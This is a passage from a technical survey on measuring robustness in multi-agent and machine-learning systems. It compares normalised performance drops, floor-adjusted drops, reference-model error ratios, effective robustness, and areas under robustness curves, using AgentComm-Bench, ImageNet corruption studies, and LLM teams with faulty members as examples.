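Rescaling the score or adding a constant to it doesn't change this drop, because a constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. If random actions would earn −150 in the reward example above, the drop is 25 / 100 = 25% whatever constant the designer adds.

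With No-Comm as the floor, AgentComm-Bench's three tasks give very different results under the most severe level of stale memory:

| Task | Floor | Clean score | Score under stale memory | NPD | Floor-adjusted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3.6% | 96.7% | 2.5% | 97.4% | 101% |
| Search | 20.7% | 26.8% | 8.7% | 67.7% | 297% |
| Perception | 95.8% | 95.8% | 14.0% | 85.4% | Undefined |

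In navigation, the correction hardly matters because the floor is close to zero. A drop of 101% means the team lost everything it had gained from communicating and ended up 1.1 points below the silent team, a gap that could be due to chance.

In search, the correction changes the conclusion. The team found 8.7% of the targets, 12 points fewer than a team that never communicates, even though an NPD of 67.7% suggests that it kept about a third of its ability. Bansal and Gangwani write that the small benefit of communication limits the damage in this task, but in their own figures the benefit is 6.1 points and the loss is 18.1, about three times as large. The loss can exceed the benefit because a wrong message can send an agent somewhere useless, whereas a missing message can only take away the benefit of communicating. Outdated messages probably keep agents at places they have already searched,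 while the silent agents wander onto new cells.

Adjusting for the floor also changes which task looks more vulnerable. Averaged over all six impairments at maximum severity, Full-Comm's NPD is 68.4% in navigation and 31.5% in search, but the floor-adjusted figures are 71% and 138%. The navigation team lost a larger share of its output but still benefited from communicating, whereas the search team would have done better without it. A team that fell exactly to the floor would lose the entire benefit of communication in either task, but its NPD would be 96.3% in navigation and only 22.8% in search.

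In perception, the floor equals the clean score, so the denominator is zero and the floor-adjusted drop is undefined. The difference in points still shows that the communicating team scores 81.8 points less than the silent one. A small denominator also makes the drop very sensitive to the floor. If the floor in search were two points higher, the drop would rise from 297% to about 440%.

Subtracting a floor makes No-Comm's drop undefined (0 / 0), so No-Comm no longer gets a perfect result. But it doesn't solve the equal-bandwidth problem, because the formula still compares each method with its own clean score. With a floor of 3.6%, ResilientComm's drop is 7.5% and Full-Comm's is 44.8%, almost the same as without the floor. It is more useful here to split ResilientComm's shortfall from Full-Comm's clean score into the part caused by shortened messages and the part caused by lost ones. At 40%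 loss, the shortfall from 96.7% is 64.8 points, of which shortened messages account for 62.5 and lost messages for 2.3.

### Choosing a fair floor

Random actions are a reasonable floor for measuring how much skill a team retains, but to test whether messages are still worth using, the floor should be a team that does as well as it can without them. No-Comm falls short of that, at least in search, because its agents wander at random and often revisit cells. Four agents with 50 steps each can visit about 200 of the grid's 400 cells. If they agreed beforehand who would cover which quarter, started near their own quarters and never retraced their steps, they could find up to about half of any randomly scattered targets without sending a message, well above the 26.8% that the communicating teams find. This stronger floor would make the denominator negative and the floor-adjusted drop meaningless,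 but readers would learn that the communicating teams were not searching very well to begin with.

For learned policies, researchers can block the messages of a team that trained with them, or they can train a separate team without messages. Blocking often gives a lower floor because the policy has learned to rely on information that no longer arrives, so this method shows how much the policy depends on its messages. A separately trained team is a fairer baseline for deciding whether to install radios at all, since an engineer could deploy it in place of the communicating team. The choice makes no difference in AgentComm-Bench's navigation task, because every communicating strategy falls to No-Comm's 3.6% when bandwidth collapses completely.

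Researchers should use the same floor for every method they compare. A lower floor makes the denominator larger and the normalised drop smaller, so a method could look more robust just because its floor was lower.

Some disturbances change the floor as well. Message loss can't affect a silent team, but larger obstacles or heavier traffic can. In that case, researchers should measure the floor at each severity and compare the team's margin above it:

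loss of margin = 1 − [P(σ) − floor(σ)] / [P(0) − floor(0)]

The upper limit can change too, because even a perfect team may achieve less when a teammate breaks down. None of these formulas accounts for this.

### Dividing by a reference model's errors

Image-recognition researchers faced similar problems earlier and often compare a model with a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate at severity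 s of corruption c, and E_ref is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_ref(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions. Because CE includes the errors that a model makes on clean images, Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a relative version that subtracts them. In the clearer notation of Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, with E(0) for the error rate on clean images, it is

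relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(0)] / Σₛ [E_ref(s, c) − E_ref(0)]

AlexNet scores 100% on both mCE and relative mCE by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It therefore looks considerably more robust than AlexNet on mCE but slightly less robust on relative mCE.

The reason becomes clear from the underlying error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich give AlexNet's average error for each corruption, and multiplying these by ResNet-50's corruption errors gives ResNet-50's:

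| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error on corrupted images | 78.9% | 61.0% |
| Increase in points | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| NPD, based on accuracy | 63% | 49% |
| Growth in errors | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |

ResNet-50's error rate is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's on clean images and 17.9 points lower on corrupted ones, so its advantage existed before the corruption and shrank slightly under it. The mCE includes that initial advantage, while the relative mCE removes it. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better general accuracy.

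NPD would have led to a conclusion more favourable to ResNet-50. AlexNet loses 63% of its correct answers and ResNet-50 only 49%, because ResNet-50's slightly larger absolute loss is divided by a much higher clean accuracy. Growth in errors favours AlexNet, so the same results can support either network, depending on the denominator.

mCE and relative mCE sometimes agree. ResNeXt-50, a later relative of ResNet-50, improves on it in both, with an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%. Its clean error is 22.9%, only one point lower than ResNet-50's, which is too small a difference to explain these improvements.

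A model that makes many errors on clean images can have a high mCE even if corruption hardly affects it. An mCE above that of the reference model is therefore not always a sign of lower robustness, although Wang and colleagues interpret it as one.

The reference model determines how much each corruption counts in an average over several corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model will do, and for a single corruption this is true, because dividing every model's errors by the same number cannot change their order. When errors are averaged with AlexNet as the reference, an extra point of error counts 1.6 times as much under brightness changes as under impulse noise, because AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for noise. In the relative version it counts almost four times as much, because brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13.0 points and noise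 raises it by 48.8. Small denominators can also produce extreme values. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a corruption error of 134% for JPEG compression but a relative corruption error of 229%.

The reference numbers also have to be the same across studies. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have prepared the corrupted images in slightly different ways, and it names the source of its AlexNet figures. It also reports the plain average error, which doesn't depend on AlexNet.

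For teams of agents, a reference method is most useful when its clean score equals that of the method being tested. At 40% message loss, ResilientComm with double the bits loses 10.6 points and Full-Comm loses 41.7, a ratio of 25%, so sending each message twice prevented three-quarters of the drop in score. At 80% message loss the ratio is 86%, so the repetition prevented only about a seventh of the drop.

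### Subtracting what the clean score predicts

NPD assumes that, without any special robustness, the score under disturbance would be proportional to the clean score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, estimated the relationship from data instead. They start with two hypothetical classifiers. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy when the test images change, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new images, but it started ten points higher and finished only one point ahead. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues ask how well a model with that clean score would normally do on the new images. The difference between the actual and the expected score is its effective robustness:

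effective robustness = P(σ) − β(P(0))

Here β is a curve fitted to models that nobody designed to be robust. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the curve satisfies

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and regression gives the values of w and b. If w = 1, the disturbance divides every model's odds of success by the same factor.

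Taori and colleagues fitted the curve to 78 standard ImageNet models. It almost perfectly matched the models' accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The most accurate network in the study, EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), scored 88.3% on the original test set. The curve predicted a drop of 8.6 points on the new images, and the actual drop was 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Its NPD, about 8.5%, does not show whether the drop was smaller or larger than usual for such an accurate model.

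A positive value doesn't guarantee that a change to a model was useful, because the change may have lowered the clean score, and the expected score with it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the difference between the disturbed scores with and without the change. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness given for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points. These networks did better than their clean scores predicted but worse than they would have done without that training. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that changes to models trained on few images often fail to improve both measures at once.

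Relative robustness is easy to calculate for teams, and it reveals the equal-bandwidth problem. At 40% message loss, switching from Full-Comm to ResilientComm lowers the navigation score by 23.1 points with the standard number of bits but raises it by 31.1 points with twice as many bits.

Effective robustness needs much more data. AgentComm-Bench has five strategies and only two distinct clean scores in navigation, so any curve through them would be arbitrary. Li and colleagues have 170 trained models per task, which is enough to attempt a fit. They would need to fit the curve only to ordinary models and use a different curve for rewards, since the logit only works for scores between 0 and 1.

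The result also depends on the choice of clean test. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the disturbed test. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the clean test used images from YFCC. In each case, the models trained on the other dataset scored lower on the clean test, which lowered the disturbed score they had to exceed to seem robust. Shi and colleagues therefore predict the disturbed score from both clean tests together. In a similar comparison with smaller images, this reduced the apparent advantage of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6.

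Performance drops can be misleading when teams train under different conditions. If one policy trained with perfect message delivery and another with 25% of messages missing, a clean test matches only the first policy's training. The second may have a lower clean score, and a smaller apparent drop, because it trained with message loss. Testing both policies at 25% loss would show whether this had happened.

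### Matching the measure to the score

Most of these measures need only the clean score, the disturbed score and a floor, so a paper that reports all three lets readers calculate whichever they prefer. The best one to emphasise depends on the score:

| Kind of score | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Share or count with a floor near zero, such as waypoints reached | NPD |
| Share or count with a floor well above zero, such as targets found | Floor-adjusted drop |
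| Reward with an arbitrary zero | Floor-adjusted drop |
| Success rate where each failure is costly | Increase in the failure rate |
| Cost, such as steps travelled | Percentage increase in cost |
| Any score whose floor is close to the clean score | Points above or below the floor |
| Success rates of many methods with varied clean scores | Effective and relative robustness |

If a reward has no sensible floor, the loss is better reported in the reward's own units than as a percentage. The team that fell from −50 to −75 lost 25 points, and the importance of that loss depends on what a point represents. If each collision lowers the reward by 5 points and nothing else has changed, the disturbance caused five more collisions per episode.

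## Robustness curves and the area beneath them

A performance drop is measured at one severity, but a deployed team will face many. Testers therefore run the frozen method at several severities and plot its mean score against severity. This robustness curve starts at the clean score, P(0), and ends at the score under the harshest condition tested. Each curve covers one method and one kind of perturbation.

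### Gradual declines, cliffs and plateaus

In a gradual decline, each increase in severity lowers the score by a similar amount. A cliff is a sharp fall between neighbouring severities. On a plateau, extra severity makes almost no difference, either because the method is robust to it or because the score is already at its minimum.

Two robustness curves can end at nearly the same point but have very different shapes. In AgentComm-Bench's navigation task, the communicating teams lose 96.3% of their clean score when bandwidth collapses completely and 97.4% at the highest level of stale memory. Bansal and Gangwani report that the score falls gradually as bandwidth shrinks but drops sharply when the agents' information is eight steps old. An engineer could avoid most of the damage from stale memory by updating it more often than that. Bandwidth has no such threshold, so any extra capacity helps.

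Many curves mix these shapes. For Full-Comm under packet loss, the preprint gives three scores as numbers: 96.7%, 55.0% and 10.0% of waypoints at 0, 40 and 80% loss. ResilientComm's results supply two more points. If each of its two copies of a message goes missing with probability p, both go missing with probability p². Two copies at 40% loss should therefore work about as well as one copy at 16% loss, and two copies at 80% as well as one at 64%. (Its lower weighting of older information has no effect in navigation.) This gives an approximate five-point curve for Full-Comm:

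| Packet loss | 0% | 16% | 40% | 64% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints reached | 96.7% | 86.1% (inferred) | 55.0% | 21.9% (inferred) | 10.0% |

The score falls by about 0.7 points for each extra percentage point of packet loss at the start, 1.3 to 1.4 in the middle and 0.7 at the end, so the curve is a shallow S.

The choice of severities limits what a curve can show. AgentComm-Bench tests stale memory at 0, 2, 4 steps and so on up to 20, so the cliff could be anywhere between six and eight steps. A test that starts too high can miss a cliff entirely. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) disturb the policy itself, for example by pruning, which removes parts of its neural network to reduce computation. When they removed 20% of the channels in the feed-forward layers of a language-model agent trained by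 reinforcement learning, its performance on WebShop, a simulated online shop, nearly collapsed. A curve whose mildest pruning level was 20% would be almost flat after the clean score and would not show whether the agent still works at 5% or 10%.

Their definition of robustness also needs to be read alongside a robustness curve. It counts a policy as robust if, for perturbations up to a given size, the policy's score rarely falls more than a set amount below its average disturbed score. A policy that scored zero under every perturbation would therefore count as robust.

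A test can also be too severe to distinguish the methods. This happens at the last point on the bandwidth curve, where every communicating strategy has dropped to the minimum score.

### Worst-case curves for classifiers

Researchers who study attacks on classifiers often compare models at a single size of perturbation. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the whole range instead. For a classifier f, an input x with the correct label y, and a perturbation size ε, their curve is

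r(ε) = share of inputs for which some x′ within distance ε of x gives f(x′) ≠ y

This curve plots errors, so it rises where a team's score would fall. Each point gives the error under the worst perturbation of any size up to ε. The curve can't fall as ε grows, because an attacker who may make larger changes can still make the smaller ones. A curve for random disturbances may fall as the disturbances get larger. If an estimated worst-case curve shows a method doing better under a stronger attack, either the search failed to find the worst attack or the improvement is due to sampling error.

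A worst-case score depends heavily on how the attacker searches for harmful changes. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested single agents that had learned to control simulated robots from a fixed set of recorded data. They altered the agents' observations by amounts from 0 to 0.3 and scored performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. In a walking task, the curve for their method, also called RORL, had an average height of 94.1 under random noise. Over the same range of alterations, the average was 71.0 when the attacker chose the most harmful of 50 random candidates, judged by the agent's own estimates of future reward, and 43.3 when the attacker instead refined 20 starting points with ten gradient steps each.

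Göpfert and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work in which one number in the input is +1 or −1 and matches the correct label with probability p. A classifier that uses only the sign of this number is wrong on a share 1 − p of inputs. No change smaller than 1 can flip the sign, so the robustness curve is flat at 1 − p until ε reaches 1, where the error jumps to 100%. A second classifier averages many weakly predictive features. It is more accurate on clean data, but a small shift in all the features at once can change its answer. Which classifier looks better therefore depends on the ε chosen for the comparison.

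The shape of a curve can also depend on how testers measure the size of a perturbation. Switching between the usual measures only stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis for a linear classifier, but it can change the curve's shape for a classifier with a curved boundary. Göpfert and colleagues construct a set of points that all lie exactly one unit from a parabola in straight-line distance, so the error jumps from 0 to 100% at ε = 1. If size instead means the largest change to any one coordinate, the same points lie at different distances from the parabola, and the error climbs in steps. A sudden jump in error can therefore come from the severity scale as well as from the method.

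### From a curve to one number

The area under the robustness curve, or AURC, reduces the curve to its average height. Testers usually calculate it with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. For severities σ₀ < σ₁ < … < σ_K,

AURC = Σₖ (σₖ₊₁ − σₖ) · [P(σₖ) + P(σₖ₊₁)] / 2 ÷ (σ_K − σ₀)

Full-Comm scores 96.7, 55.0 and 10.0 at 0, 40 and 80% packet loss. The average height of its curve is (96.7 + 55.0) / 2 = 75.9 over the first half of the range and (55.0 + 10.0) / 2 = 32.5 over the second, or 54.2 overall. Bansal and Gangwani divide this average by the clean score, which gives a clean-normalised AURC of 54.2 / 96.7 = 56.0%. ResilientComm scores 96.7, 86.1 and 21.9 at the same loss rates, so its average height is 72.7 and its clean-normalised AURC is 75.2%.

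The clean-normalised AURC follows directly from the normalised performance drop. Since P(σ) = P(0) · [1 − NPD(σ)], averaging over the range and dividing by P(0) gives

AURC / P(0) = 1 − average NPD

Full-Comm's 56.0% therefore means that its score is on average 44.0% below its clean score between 0 and 80% loss. The identity also means that the area has the same faults as NPD. For example, No-Comm gets 100%, and ResilientComm gets 80.0% with messages cut to half length but 75.2% with full messages, even though the average height of its curve is only 27.4 with the shorter messages and 72.7 with full ones.

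As before, it helps to subtract a floor, here No-Comm's score. If only the part of the score above that floor counts, Full-Comm keeps about 25% of the benefit of communication in search and 62% in navigation. Its published AURC, averaged over the six impairments, makes search look less vulnerable, at 83.0% compared with 63.3% for navigation.

The preprint's areas for packet loss, computed from all eleven severities, are 57.1% for Full-Comm and 78.3% for ResilientComm. Using only three severities gives an area within about one percentage point for Full-Comm and about three for ResilientComm. The error is larger for ResilientComm because its curve lies above the straight lines joining the three points. Duplication hides most of the damage at low loss rates, and the score then falls quickly. Estimating ResilientComm's scores at 20% and 60% loss from the inferred Full-Comm curve raises its area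 from 75.2% to 77.5%, which closes most of the gap to 78.3%.

Cliffs cause larger errors because the trapezoid rule replaces the sudden fall with a slope across the whole gap between two tested severities. The area can be wrong by up to half the size of the fall multiplied by the gap's share of the severity range. Suppose the navigation score under stale memory stays at 96.7% up to six steps and is 2.5% from eight steps onwards. The eleven-level grid gives an area of about 37%, while a test at 0, 10 and 20 steps gives 27%.

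### When messages are lost in bursts

Bansal and Gangwani also tested navigation with losses that come in bursts. They used a Gilbert–Elliott channel, which switches between a good state that loses 2% of messages and a bad state that loses 95%. They adjusted the switching probabilities to match the target loss rate. The last column is calculated from their three published scores:

| Losses | Strategy | No loss | 40% loss | 80% loss | Clean-normalised AURC |
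|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Full-Comm | 96.7% | 55.0% | 10.0% | 56.0% |
| Independent | ResilientComm | 96.7% | 86.1% | 21.9% | 75.2% |
| In bursts | Full-Comm | 96.7% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 57.3% |
| In bursts | ResilientComm | 96.7% | 68.3% | 17.5% | 64.8% |

Duplication seems to help less when losses come in bursts than when they are independent, but the difference is barely visible at 80% loss. There, ResilientComm reaches 2.2 times as many waypoints as Full-Comm with independent losses and 2.1 times as many with bursts. At 40% loss, its lead shrinks from 31.1 points with independent losses to 10.0 with bursts. Its lead in area falls from 19.2 points to 7.5.

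Duplication helps much less when losses come in bursts, because both copies usually meet the same bad channel. To lose 40% of messages on average, the channel must be in the bad state about 41% of the time. If both copies always meet the same state, the bad state loses both with probability 0.95², or about 90%, so duplication reduces the loss from 40% to only 37%, compared with 16% if losses were independent. ResilientComm's 10-point lead is larger than such a small reduction would suggest, so the channel may sometimes switch between the two copies, or the 30 episodes may have been lucky.

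The burst length is also uncertain. The preprint describes a 90% chance of staying in the current state at each step. If that applied to both states, the channel would spend half its time in each and lose 48.5% of messages, whatever the target.

Bansal and Gangwani write that Full-Comm does slightly worse with bursts. This is true at 80% loss, but at 40% loss it does slightly better with bursts, and the area under its curve is also slightly better. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

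### Early and late damage

Comparing the area with the final score shows whether the damage comes early or late. If a score declined in a straight line, its clean-normalised area would be

[1 + P(σ_K) / P(0)] / 2

A larger area means that the method holds up at first and loses most of its score later. A smaller one means that mild disturbances do most of the damage. Here are some of AgentComm-Bench's areas beside the straight-line values:

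| Task and impairment | Strategy | Share of clean score left at the end | Area for a straight decline | Actual area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, packet loss | Full-Comm | 10% | 55% | 57.1% |
| Navigation, packet loss | ResilientComm | 23% | 61% | 78.3% |
| Navigation, asynchronous updates | Full-Comm | 54% | 77% | 68.9% |
| Navigation, asynchronous updates | ResilientComm | 72% | 86% | 87.2% |
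| Perception, corrupted content | All that communicate | 15% | 57% | About 19% (inferred) |

Under asynchronous updates, Full-Comm loses much of its score early but still has more than half of it at the end. ResilientComm's score falls almost linearly.

The preprint does not give the perception area in the last row, but its tables contain enough information to calculate it. The communicating strategies have a clean-normalised AURC of 73.0% in perception, averaged over six impairments. Latency, packet loss, bandwidth collapse and asynchronous updates do no harm in this task, so each contributes 100%. The other two impairments, stale memory and conflicting sensor evidence, must therefore average

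(6 × 73.0 − 4 × 100) / 2 = 19.0%

F1 falls from 95.8% to 14.0% by the highest severity, both when information is delayed and when observations are corrupted. If it fell all the way at the first non-zero level and stayed there, the area would be 18.9%, which matches the reported results. If both falls came one level later, each area would be 27.4% and the average over six impairments would be 75.8% instead of 73.0%. Almost all the damage must therefore occur by the first non-zero level, when information is two steps old or 4% of observations are corrupted.

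A separate test in the preprint supports this for stale memory, with an F1 of 14.0% at 4, 8, 12 and 20 steps. The drop of 85.4% "at maximum severity" is practically the same as the drop at the mildest severity tested, and raising the severity further makes no difference.

### How the axis and range can decide the winner

An area gives each part of the severity axis a weight equal to its length, so the spacing of the axis matters. Suppose that two methods have these scores:

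| Severity | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Method B | 60 | 50 | 45 |

On a linear axis, the interval from 1 to 10 makes up 91% of the range, and B wins there. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase has the same length, it makes up half:

| Summary | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area on a linear axis | 47.3 | 48.2 | B |
| Area on a logarithmic axis | 57.5 | 51.3 | A |
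| Area from 0.1 to 1 only | 70.0 | 55.0 | A |
| Score at severity 10 | 40 | 45 | B |

This can only happen because the curves cross. If one method scores higher at every severity, its average score is higher whatever scale the severity axis uses. Dividing by the clean score removes that guarantee, as ResilientComm's shortened messages showed. A logarithmic axis also has no place for zero severity, so the clean score has to be reported separately.

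The benchmark in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) shows how strong the effect can be. Zhang and colleagues trained single agents in one simulated environment and tested them while varying one physical parameter at a time. In a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, the joint's damping was 0.000002 in training, and the test used 20 values sampled uniformly from there up to 0.2. About 90% of values sampled this way exceed 0.02, which is 10,000 times the training value, whereas only a fifth of the range lies above 0.02 on a logarithmic axis. The six methods' areas, between 137 and 170 out of a possible 1,000, therefore mostly reflect behaviour under enormous changes in damping and contain almost no information about small ones.

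The same study varies the length of the pole from 0.3 to 3.0, with a training value of 1.0. Both ends are about a factor of three from the training value, but on a linear axis longer poles get 74% of the weight in the area and shorter ones get 26%. The undisturbed case lies inside the range instead of at the left-hand end, so the area averages over changes in two directions.

Where the range stops matters as well. For packet loss, the published scores give the following clean-normalised areas, if both strategies fall to No-Comm's 3.6% when every message is lost:

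| Range of packet loss | Full-Comm | ResilientComm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40% | 78.4% | 94.5% |
| 0 to 80% | 56.0% | 75.2% |
| 0 to 100% | 46.2% | 62.8% |

Neither strategy changes between the rows. AURCs from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same task, perturbation, range and axis.

One way to choose the weights is by how often the team will meet each severity. A linear-axis AURC is the expected score of a team that is equally likely to meet any severity in the range. That is a strange assumption for packet loss between 0 and 80%, since Bansal and Gangwani give 5 to 30% as the usual range for wireless links between robots, and more than 60% of their axis lies above 30%. If an operator knew that 70% of missions had no loss, 25% had 40% loss and 5% had 80% loss, the expected score would be 0.70 · P(0) + 0.25 · P(40) + 0.05 · P(80), which is 81.9% for Full-Comm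 and 90.3% for ResilientComm.

### Variants of the area

Several papers use similar names for measures that average different things. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker's Robust-AUC replaces the mean score with a low one:

Robust-AUC = area under Q₁₀(v) ÷ (v_max − v_min)

Here v is the value of the physical parameter, and Q₁₀(v) is the 10% quantile of the returns at that value, the level that the worst tenth of episodes fall below. The quantile is computed from 100 episodes, 20 for each of five training seeds. It rewards consistency much more than a mean does. Suppose four of a method's five policies always score 1,000 and the fifth always scores zero. The mean is 800, but the quantile is zero because a fifth of the episodes score zero. A method that always scores 500 would beat this one on Robust-AUC but lose on the mean. An operator who will deploy a single policy without testing it further may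 well prefer the quantile, but one who can test all five and keep the best would not.

Yang and colleagues use the plain average of the scores at N attack sizes, which they call the robust score, and a second version that gives stronger attacks more weight:

robust score = (1 / N) · Σᵢ P(σᵢ)

weighted robust score = 2 / [N(N + 1)] · Σᵢ i · P(σᵢ)

The weight i is an attack's position in order of size, so with many evenly spaced sizes the stronger half gets about three-quarters of the total weight. In a task with a simulated running robot under random noise, the weighting changes which of two close methods ranks higher. The rival method EDAC scores 59.2 to RORL's 58.6 without weighting, but 57.0 to RORL's 57.4 with it. SAC-10, a simpler rival, beats both methods on either score, with 60.1 unweighted and 57.9 weighted. Yang and colleagues state that RORL consistently outperforms both rivals,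 which is true of the averages over five attacks but not of every attack.

The weights depend on an attack's position, not its size, so they do not account for uneven spacing between sizes. In the invented example above, method A scores higher than B on both the plain score (60.0 to 51.7) and the weighted score (51.7 to 49.2), although B scores higher on a linear axis. The paper's plots also average neighbouring points in groups of three, which would make a sudden drop look gradual.

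Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. They altered the agents' camera images in 20 simulated control tasks and summarised the results with a "clean-normalized" area:

nAUC = area under P(ε) ÷ [(ε_K − ε₀) · C]

C is a fixed constant for each set of tasks, not the agent's clean score as its name suggests. It is 1,000 for the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores go up to 1,000, and 1 for MetaWorld, which uses success rates. In the Control Suite, the agent Dreamer has a clean score of 943 and Dreamer-Pro has 859. If an attack had no effect on Dreamer-Pro, its nAUC would be 0.859. Dreamer would get the same value after losing an average of 8.9% of its clean score. Dividing by each agent's own clean score would instead give 1 for Dreamer-Pro and 0.911 for Dreamer. The two methods give similar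 values in MetaWorld, where all four agents have clean success rates of at least 97%.

Dividing by a constant is reasonable because it preserves the order of average heights and a weak agent cannot gain from its low clean score. But the name is misleading, because readers may take an nAUC of 0.86 to mean that an agent kept 86% of its clean performance. The reported nAUC also averages over single-step and multi-step attacks. If the multi-step attack does more damage, this average is higher than the worst-case area computed from the study's own attacks.

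| Measure | What it averages | How it scales the result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-normalised AURC | Mean score, weighted by distance along the axis | Divides by the method's own clean score |
| Robust-AUC | 10% quantile of returns, weighted by distance along the axis | Leaves returns in their own units |
| Robust score | Mean score, with equal weight for each tested severity | Sets random behaviour at 0 and an expert at 100 |
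| Weighted robust score | Mean score, with more weight for stronger attacks | Sets random behaviour at 0 and an expert at 100 |
| nAUC | Mean score, weighted by distance along the axis | Divides by a constant for each set of tasks |

### How much disturbance a method can take

A robustness curve also works in reverse. Instead of choosing a severity and reading off the score, a tester can choose a loss and read off the severity that causes it. For a loss x, the critical severity is

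σ_crit(x) = the smallest σ at which NPD(σ) ≥ x

With straight lines between the three published scores, the packet loss that halves the clean navigation score is:

| Losses | Full-Comm | ResilientComm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 46% | 64% |
| In bursts | 48% | 56% |

The 64% figure is probably a little low. If the value of a single copy halves at 46% loss, the value of two independent copies should halve at √0.46, or about 68%. The straight-line estimate is lower because there is no published score between 40 and 80% loss.

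Critical severity is measured in the same units as the disturbance, so an engineer can compare it with the specification of a radio or a sensor. Changing the severity axis from linear to logarithmic can change which method has the higher critical severity only if it changes how a tester interpolates between points. Adding harsher tests beyond the threshold does not affect critical severity.

However, the tester's choice of threshold can also decide the winner. In the invented example, A tolerates more disturbance if the score must stay above 55, and B tolerates more if it must stay above 45. Setting the threshold as a share of each method's own clean score also brings back the problem with weak methods. ResilientComm with shortened messages loses half of its clean score only at 69% packet loss, which makes it look more tolerant than the version with full messages. But if the team must reach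 half of all waypoints, the shortened version fails even without packet loss. A fixed requirement like this is usually more useful to someone choosing a method.

Some methods never reach the threshold within the tested range. At 500 milliseconds of latency, Full-Comm still reaches 65.8% of its waypoints, so its half-loss latency is more than 500 milliseconds. Entering 500 in an average would understate its tolerance. In the perception task, by contrast, corrupted content makes performance collapse before the first tested level, so the critical severity could be anywhere below that level.

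A robustness curve can be read the same way when it plots performance against how often a disturbance occurs. Zhang, Tan and colleagues include attacks that alter only every nth camera image, partly to find the lowest frequency that destabilises an agent.

For classifiers, the area and the critical severity are closely related. Each input has a critical size, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Göpfert and colleagues define a "margin curve", which plots the share of inputs whose answer can be altered by a change of size ε. The area above this curve, up to the largest size tested, equals the average critical size, with inputs whose answer can't be altered within that range counted at the largest size.

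The same holds approximately for a team, if a team that misses a waypoint at one severity would also miss it at every higher one. Under that assumption, Full-Comm's area of 56.0% over a range of 80 percentage points means that it can still reach a waypoint it reaches in clean conditions up to about 45% packet loss, on average. For ResilientComm, the average limit is about 60% packet loss.

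## Faulty and unfamiliar teammates

Sometimes the disturbance is a teammate that breaks down, makes frequent mistakes, works against the team, or behaves in ways the others never encountered in training. The usual measures still apply, but severity is harder to define, and some of the loss may be unavoidable however well the other agents respond.

### Measuring how bad a teammate is

Testers can grade the severity of teammate faults by how many teammates are faulty, how often they err or how harmful each error is. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues) lets an attacker force at most K bad actions on a team during a StarCraft battle. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a probability p that one agent loses control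 of its action at each time step. In a battle of 60 steps, p = 0.2 produces about 12 faulty actions, but 12 random mistakes may do far less harm than 12 timed by an attacker.

The way errors are spread also matters. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, gave 164 programming problems to six teams of language-model agents, each with one faulty member. They controlled both the share of its messages that contained errors and the share of wrong lines in each of those messages. Multiplying the two gives the overall share of wrong lines, if all messages are equally long:

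| Messages with errors | Wrong lines in each of them | Wrong lines overall | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 64.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 60.6% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 52.9% |
| 20% | 40% | 8% | 53.1% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 60% | 12% | 53.8% |

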